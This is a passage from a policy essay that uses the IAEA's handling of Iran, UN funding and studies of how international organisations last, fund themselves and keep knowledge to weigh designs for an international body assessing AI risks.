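The agency's dealings with Iran show the value of keeping records for a long time. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that the country was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then began to reconstruct nearly two decades of undeclared work. In December 2015, as part of a nuclear deal with Iran, the board stopped considering whether Iran had once worked on a weapon, but the agency kept its evidence. After Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018, inspectors used the new information to choose sites to sample, and found uranium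 particles at places that Iran had never declared.

Inspectors could also check old figures against new measurements. In 2022 they examined uranium from metal-making experiments of the late 1990s and found that the amount did not match what Iran had declared. Many of the staff who first asked about such experiments would have left by then under the seven-year rule, but their successors could still identify a discrepancy more than 20 years old. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

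The agency raised these questions at an awkward time. Nine days after completing that assessment, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that he was working intensively with Iran and the United States to support their negotiations. A cautious official might have delayed the assessment. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. Critics have accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext, although Grossi said that week that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

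People can easily blame the agency's staff for decisions that governments made. In *IAEA safeguards under pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), the former agency official Tariq Rauf distinguishes the Director General and staff, who report, from the member states they answer to. Governments also attack the reports. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Ulyanov, 2026), Russia joined Iran and China in calling a report on Iran legally invalid. The agency kept reporting, and in September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026).

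### What the agency no longer knows

Since June 2025, inspectors have had no access to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed. The IAEA (2025) told its board that they had returned to many undamaged sites by that November. Renewed fighting forced them to stop all fieldwork in February 2026, and they resumed around the start of June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power plant.

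In a statement to the board on 8 June, the IAEA (2026) acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency still has its measurements of how much uranium there was in June 2025, but it cannot tell where the uranium is now without checking again.

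Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began and the plant went uninspected. By November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency, which needs Iran's permission to return, called the general lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

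Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The argument has some merit, since a list of where the uranium survived would also help anyone planning to bomb it. But the longer the gap in monitoring lasts, the harder it will be to close. Iran had already restricted monitoring of its centrifuge production in 2021, and the agency later concluded that it could not restore that part of the record.

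### Dues that arrive late

The agency received €423 million in assessed contributions in 2024 and €259 million in voluntary contributions, which made up more than a third of its revenue. Donors gave €23 million less for work in Ukraine that year than in 2023, but €7 million more for a food programme. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) traces this reliance to the 1980s, when the main contributors began to hold down the budgets of UN organisations and some then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

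The recent crisis came from members' dues, supposedly the safer part of the agency's funding. At the end of 2024, members owed €48.8 million for that year and earlier ones. A year later they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, according to a statement by the EU (2026). The agency had already warned of a serious cash shortage in November 2025, when the EU (2025) said that all EU member states had paid. By June 2026, more than half of the agency's members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for that year, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

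The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the regular budget. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government that always pays a year late can cause a shortage and still keep its vote. The agency was still inspecting and reporting in November, but the funding problem remained. In October, Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) described American limits on money for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself considered useful to national security. Years earlier, Findlay's *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* had examined funding alternatives, including an endowment, a contingency fund and a charge on users of nuclear technology.

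Such dependence could make the agency reluctant to contradict its main funders, but it has contradicted the largest, the United States, at least once. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. It afterwards opposed a third term for ElBaradei but could not win enough support on the board.

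### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of a similar idea the following month. Such an agency would correct the main weakness of the Safety Report and the UN AI Panel, which is that they depend on what companies choose to disclose.

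Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the agency has fixed thresholds for concern, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody has defined an amount of AI capability that corresponds to loss of control, and an inventory check would not reveal that a thief had copied a finished model. Supporters of inspection usually answer that an agency could track the specialised chips needed to train the largest models, because few companies make them and big data centres are hard to hide. Tracking chips would become less effective as developers learned to get the same results from fewer of them.

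An AI agency would also face a political difficulty, because the leading developers are in the United States and China and it would have to inspect the most powerful countries first. Most countries that accept full nuclear inspections have no nuclear weapons, while the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers open only selected civilian facilities. The United States and China are already late in paying for nuclear inspections, even though most of these take place in other countries.

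An AI agency might also develop too slowly. After 1957, governments took about 15 years to put full safeguards into effect and another 25 to agree on the protocol. An agency that developed at this pace would be no help if Christiano's three-year forecast is right, though it might help on Erdil's longer timetable if governments started soon.

An AI body could copy some of the agency's strengths without waiting for a treaty.

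| Strength | Where it comes from | Could an AI body have it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and handovers that outlast staff | long life and written procedures | yes, if the body pays someone to keep them between terms |
| Time to carry out a long reform | a mandate with no end date | only if governments stop requiring renewal |
| Measurements on site | inspection powers | only where companies or governments grant access |
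| Checking old declarations against new evidence | both | partly, for tests that outsiders can repeat |

Of these, access would add most to what existing AI bodies know. The UN AI Panel could keep a file on every major developer and still, like the inspectors at Tuwaitha, check only what it was shown. METR had more access at Anthropic in 2026, but the company could redact its published findings. In Iraq, inspectors with sweeping temporary rights discovered within a few months what a permanent agency with narrow rights had missed for nine years. But Iraq granted those rights only after losing a war, and no government has yet offered anything similar for AI.

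## What studies of many organisations found about duration, money and memory

Governments looking for a model for an AI institution often turn to the IPCC or the IAEA. United Nations University warned in an October 2025 brief that policymakers rely on a few such famous examples and can overlook important differences in politics and incentives. The nine cases have a similar weakness, since several are well known mainly because something went wrong. Political scientists have also compared dozens or hundreds of agreements and organisations. They used much better samples, but mostly recorded how long the bodies lasted, who paid for them and how well they worked, rather than what the bodies warned of.

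### Why governments choose end dates

Governments can be serious about an agreement that has an end date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty records, dating from 1925 to 2004. More than half had an end date, and governments often followed one such agreement with another. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a book chapter on the same data, reports that over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had an end date.

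The main explanation for end dates is uncertainty. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that a government may refuse to join an agreement if it expects later events to change what it gains. A limited term protects it from being stuck with a bad deal. To test this, one set of coders judged how uncertain the consequences of each agreement were, and a separate set recorded its provisions, so that no coder's view of the uncertainty could influence how they classified the provisions. Uncertainty was high for 60 per cent of the agreements, and these were more likely to have end dates.

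The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to stabilise prices, is an example. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand and wanted flexibility. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent agreement, because it disliked cartels and wanted this one only to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War.

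Each renewal let governments see who had gained under the old terms and adjust the new ones. But results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, which sets out a mathematical model of this learning, shows that the case for renegotiating weakens as this variation grows. This matters for a panel that watches a slow risk, because if a year passes without a serious AI incident, governments cannot easily tell whether the danger is small, whether developers were careful or whether they were lucky. They would learn little about the risk from a yearly review, though they could still check whether the panel had published on time.

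Even without a fixed renewal date, governments can revise agreements as they learn. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties that protect foreign investors and argued that governments renegotiate them after learning more about their legal and political consequences. Governments could revise an open-ended mandate in the same way if they had the right to reopen it, although a government content with the old terms would have less reason to cooperate.

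A short term also makes it easier to get started. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. If a renewal took as long as the original talks, the first one would use up all the time saved, but renewals are probably quicker when nobody wants to change much. The comparison can't prove that end dates speed up negotiations, because governments may choose them for subjects on which they can agree quickly anyway.

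These studies are about agreements, most of which do not create an intergovernmental body. Farmers and importers are still there after a coffee agreement ends, whereas a panel's staff look for other jobs when its mandate ends. Koremenos's evidence therefore explains well why governments like end dates, but it cannot show how end dates affect the people who work under them.

### How organisations end

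Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Of those that died, 22 per cent did so within ten years of their founding and 51 per cent within twenty.

| How the organisation ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | International Refugee Organization, 1952 |
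| Its members dissolved it | 58 | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| It faded away through inactivity | 48 | Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged with or joined another body | 40 | two European space organisations, 1975 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

Most of these organisations never had an end date, and without knowing how many did, we cannot calculate what share of those expired. The low number of deaths by expiry, only four, therefore does not show that end dates are harmless. Successors and mergers account for 101 of the 218 deaths, so in nearly half the cases another organisation was there to take over at least some of the work. The UN's refugee agency, for example, continued many of the International Refugee Organization's activities. The count does not show whether the new staff could find or understand the old files.

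Organisations with members from all over the world lasted longer than regional ones, and those with several broad purposes lasted longer than those with one narrow purpose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that these organisations could shift their activities when circumstances changed. Technical and scientific organisations were also less likely to end than other types. When they did, it was often in peacetime, and a new body with a similar task frequently replaced them. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up study, found that outside shocks, such as wars and economic crises, were a leading reason organisations ended.

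The study left out bodies like a worldwide scientific panel on AI, although its findings suggest that such a panel should do well. It included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and a founding agreement made directly between governments. Of the nine cases, only WHO and the IAEA clearly qualify. The IPCC and the UN AI Panel do not, because existing organisations created them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites an earlier study, covering 1981 to 1992, which found that bodies created this way ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate than organisations that governments had founded directly.

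An organisation's size also affects its survival. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that only 21 major organisations had died since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones. Size and permanence tend to go together, so a comparison of permanent agencies with small temporary panels could easily attribute the agencies' security to their mandates when it comes from their many members, large staffs and important work.

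### Organisations that live on without doing much

An international organisation can survive without working well. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classified each one year by year. An organisation was alive if it held at least one meeting a year and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. It was a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than that. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were effectively dead.

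Organisations could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union in North Africa stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and met in full again in 2012. An organisation's age had no clear relationship with its vitality in Gray's statistical models. Age differs from mandate length, but the result does not support the idea that institutions become more active simply by lasting.

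Organisations did tend to have more vitality when their staff had more freedom in practice to make policy and when good people wanted to work there. Gray estimated the second from the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for living in the organisation's headquarters city. For Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean organisation CARICOM is based, that supplement was 25 per cent in 2007. A 2012 review found that CARICOM's young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs, and that the committed older staff at the top, many of them past retirement age, had few potential successors. CARICOM has a permanent secretariat, but its knowledge was held by staff who were about to leave.

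The measure of vitality is rough, because trade can grow for reasons unrelated to an organisation, and a trade body may do useful work that does not show up in its members' exports. There is also no obvious equivalent for a scientific panel. Counting the UN AI Panel's meetings and reports would not show whether it had told governments anything they needed to know.

Inactivity is not always a failure either, because a dormant organisation can preserve its legal authority, institutional memory and means of coordination at relatively low cost until governments want them again (Gray 2026, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*). After the Marshall Plan ended in the 1950s, the organisation that had coordinated the aid in Europe kept meeting but achieved little. Its members then used it to negotiate a new purpose, and in 1961 it became the OECD. WHO's work on drug resistance was similarly dormant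 in the ten years after 2001.

The brief is a guide for policymakers and does not test its advice statistically. Its most useful advice is to find out whether an inactive body lacks political support or lacks staff and money. The IPCC's main problem in 2026 was a lack of agreement among governments, while WHO's in 2025 was a lack of money for salaries.

### Who decides what the money is for

WHO's reliance on earmarked money is typical of the UN system. Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, calculated that donors had earmarked 61 per cent of the system's $60 billion budget in 2021. Assessed contributions now provide 27 per cent of the system's income, according to The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024). In 2022 earmarked money made up 87 per cent of income at the children's agency UNICEF, 88 per cent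 at the UN Development Programme and 97 per cent at the World Food Programme.

Graham traced the UN's funding rules back to the 1940s and found that the shift toward earmarked funding began much earlier than most analysts assume. The UN first used voluntary contributions to expand its technical assistance, and its rules barred donors from attaching conditions. Governments began to relax those rules in the 1960s because countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden had offered extra money for particular purposes. Nobody intended to take control of spending away from the members as a group. But the relaxed rules stayed in place, and some 40 years later donors were giving earmarked money in place of unconditional contributions as well as on top of them.

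This loss of control was itself a slow change that few people noticed. Each step was too small to provoke much opposition, and the members kept their equal votes throughout, but those votes decided much less by the time earmarked money had become dominant. The institutions were permanent and had good archives, yet this did not prevent the change. A historian of the rules later used the archives to work out what had happened.

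In 2018 UN members adopted a Funding Compact, under which donors would give more flexible money in return for greater openness and efficiency. The unconditional share of voluntary funding has since fallen further. Graham expects that any real shift away from earmarking would reduce total funding, because donors value the control earmarking gives them. An AI panel may therefore realistically have to choose between accepting earmarked money and receiving less.

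In *Funding Global Governance*, a legal analysis, Daugirdas (2021) argued that earmarking puts two kinds of work at particular risk: setting standards, and judging how governments behave and publicly criticising those that fall short. Both are close to what an AI assessment body does. A donor gets visible credit for a new clinic but little for a chapter on loss of control, and a government or company that the chapter embarrasses may complain to the donor. The argument is plausible, though the preparedness board shows that donors sometimes pay for warnings because they want others to hear them.

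Later research has tested whether earmarking makes organisations less effective. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023) started from the idea that a common budget dilutes each donor's influence, because donors must decide together how to use it. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) compared World Bank projects with varying amounts of earmarked funding and found that earmarking raised the cost of supervision and lowered project performance, largely because donors demanded extra reporting. Performance suffered similarly at four of five other development institutions they examined.

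That is fairly strong evidence, since the researchers could compare many projects within one organisation and used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of earmarking from the effect of donors' choice of projects. But a road or an irrigation scheme has a planned result that an evaluator can check. Nobody has a comparable rating for a warning, which may look excessive for years before it proves correct. The finding about paperwork probably also applies to bodies that track AI risks. A secretariat of 20 people that reports separately to four donors will have less time to read the research.

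### Independence on paper and in practice

The political scientist Ranjit Lall, who also contributed to the Oxford proposals for the AI summits, compared the performance of about 50 international organisations in a 2017 article and a later book. He used the formal evaluations that donor governments had begun to publish. Lall found evidence that an organisation's work suffers when governments use it for narrow national purposes. He found less evidence for the problem many scholars had worried about, that international officials would pursue their own interests unless governments watched them closely.

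In this account, organisations with more independence from governments perform better, but their founding rules cannot guarantee that independence. Governments can ignore the rules, withhold money or pressure individual officials. An organisation keeps its independence through allies, such as charities or other international bodies that depend on its work, and through work so technical that governments find it hard to interfere. Lall illustrated this with the UN's food agencies. The World Food Programme had close partners that helped it deliver food and supported it against governments that wanted to steer it. The Food and Agriculture Organization had fewer such allies and performed worse.

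Gray reached a compatible result with a different sample, measuring the autonomy that staff exercised in practice, which was often less than their organisation's treaty provided for. If both findings are right, designers of an AI panel may be giving too much attention to the length of its term. A three-year panel with a technical subject and scientists around the world who rely on its reports could be harder to pressure than a permanent panel without allies.

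Lall's evidence is limited because the evaluators worked for governments that also fund these organisations. They probably valued good management and visible results, and may not have given credit for reporting unwelcome news. Good performance could also cause independence, because governments tend to leave successful organisations alone. Lall's comparison of the food agencies eases this concern but can't rule it out.

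### Where organisations keep what they know

NATO has existed since 1949 and has an office that collects lessons from its operations. For a 2018 book on how the alliance remembers its mistakes, Heidi Hardt interviewed 120 senior civilian and military officials at NATO and found that many avoided using the official system to report strategic mistakes. Reporting such an error could embarrass their own government or a colleague and damage their career. They relied instead on private conversations, personal contacts and their own notes.

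These informal methods worked as long as the right people still worked at NATO. But officials there change posts often, so knowledge of a serious error could depend on a handful of people who would soon leave. NATO is permanent and had a database, yet it had the weakness that critics expect of a temporary panel. Hardt studied only one organisation, and officers who planned a failed operation have more to hide than scientists who disagree about a probability. Even so, the study suggests that an AI panel should not rely on a file of "lessons learned" unless members can write in it without harming themselves. They may be franker about which government tried to soften a paragraph if the file stays closed until they have left.

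Short contracts make the problem worse. In 2014 the UN Joint Inspection Unit published a review of consultants and other workers without staff contracts across the UN system. It found that organisations used them for long periods to do the regular work of staff, often to save money or avoid slow hiring, and warned of high turnover. A list of permanent posts can therefore make an organisation look more stable than it is. The inspectors examined contracts and working conditions but did not measure whether the reports these workers helped write got worse.

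The present funding crisis is likely to increase the pressure to hire in this way. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* describes a UN whose mandates keep expanding while its money becomes more fragmented and conditional. Such an organisation has regular work but cannot be sure of paying anyone to do it for long. WHO's recent cuts show how quickly this can affect even an agency with a secure mandate. Lost knowledge will be harder to see than lost posts, because people notice it only when they need an answer that a former colleague could have given.

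### Why mandate length is hard to isolate

None of these studies measured whether the length of a body's mandate changes how often it warns of distant risks. Koremenos recorded end dates but not what bodies later published. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded closures, and Gray recorded meetings and trade. Lall's evaluations and Hardt's interviews provide more evidence about the quality of an organisation's work, but neither researcher set out to compare short mandates with long ones.

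A simple comparison of bodies with short and long mandates would be misleading, because governments tend to give short terms to bodies they distrust and to subjects on which they disagree. The UN Human Rights Council, for instance, normally appoints experts on a theme such as housing for three years at a time but experts on a particular country for one. If the country experts were more cautious, the cause might be the yearly vote on renewal or the hostility of the government they were investigating.

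An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 100 bodies work on subjects that governments trust and 100 on subjects they distrust. A body on a trusted subject has a 60 per cent chance of warning early, and one on a distrusted subject has a 30 per cent chance, perhaps because governments withhold information from it. Mandate length makes no difference. Governments give short mandates to 20 of the bodies on trusted subjects and 80 of those on distrusted subjects.

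| Mandate | Trusted subjects | Distrusted subjects | All bodies that warn early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 36 per cent |
| No end date | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54 per cent |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that permanence makes bodies much more likely to warn. But if the distrusted subjects were more dangerous, and the bodies that studied them had the 60 per cent chance of warning, short mandates would appear to make warnings more likely by the same margin.

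Researchers could make better comparisons by following one body through several terms and checking whether its language softens as each renewal approaches. This would keep the subject and membership roughly constant. They could have different people code the mandates and the warnings, as Koremenos did for problems and provisions. They could also study bodies whose terms changed length, although political support may change at the same time, as it did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

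The hardest part would be deciding which warnings were good. Researchers would have to count false alarms as well as early successes. They can do this for pandemics or sea-level rise, where later events have settled at least some of the questions. For loss of control over AI, they would have to score the warnings before knowing whether they were right.
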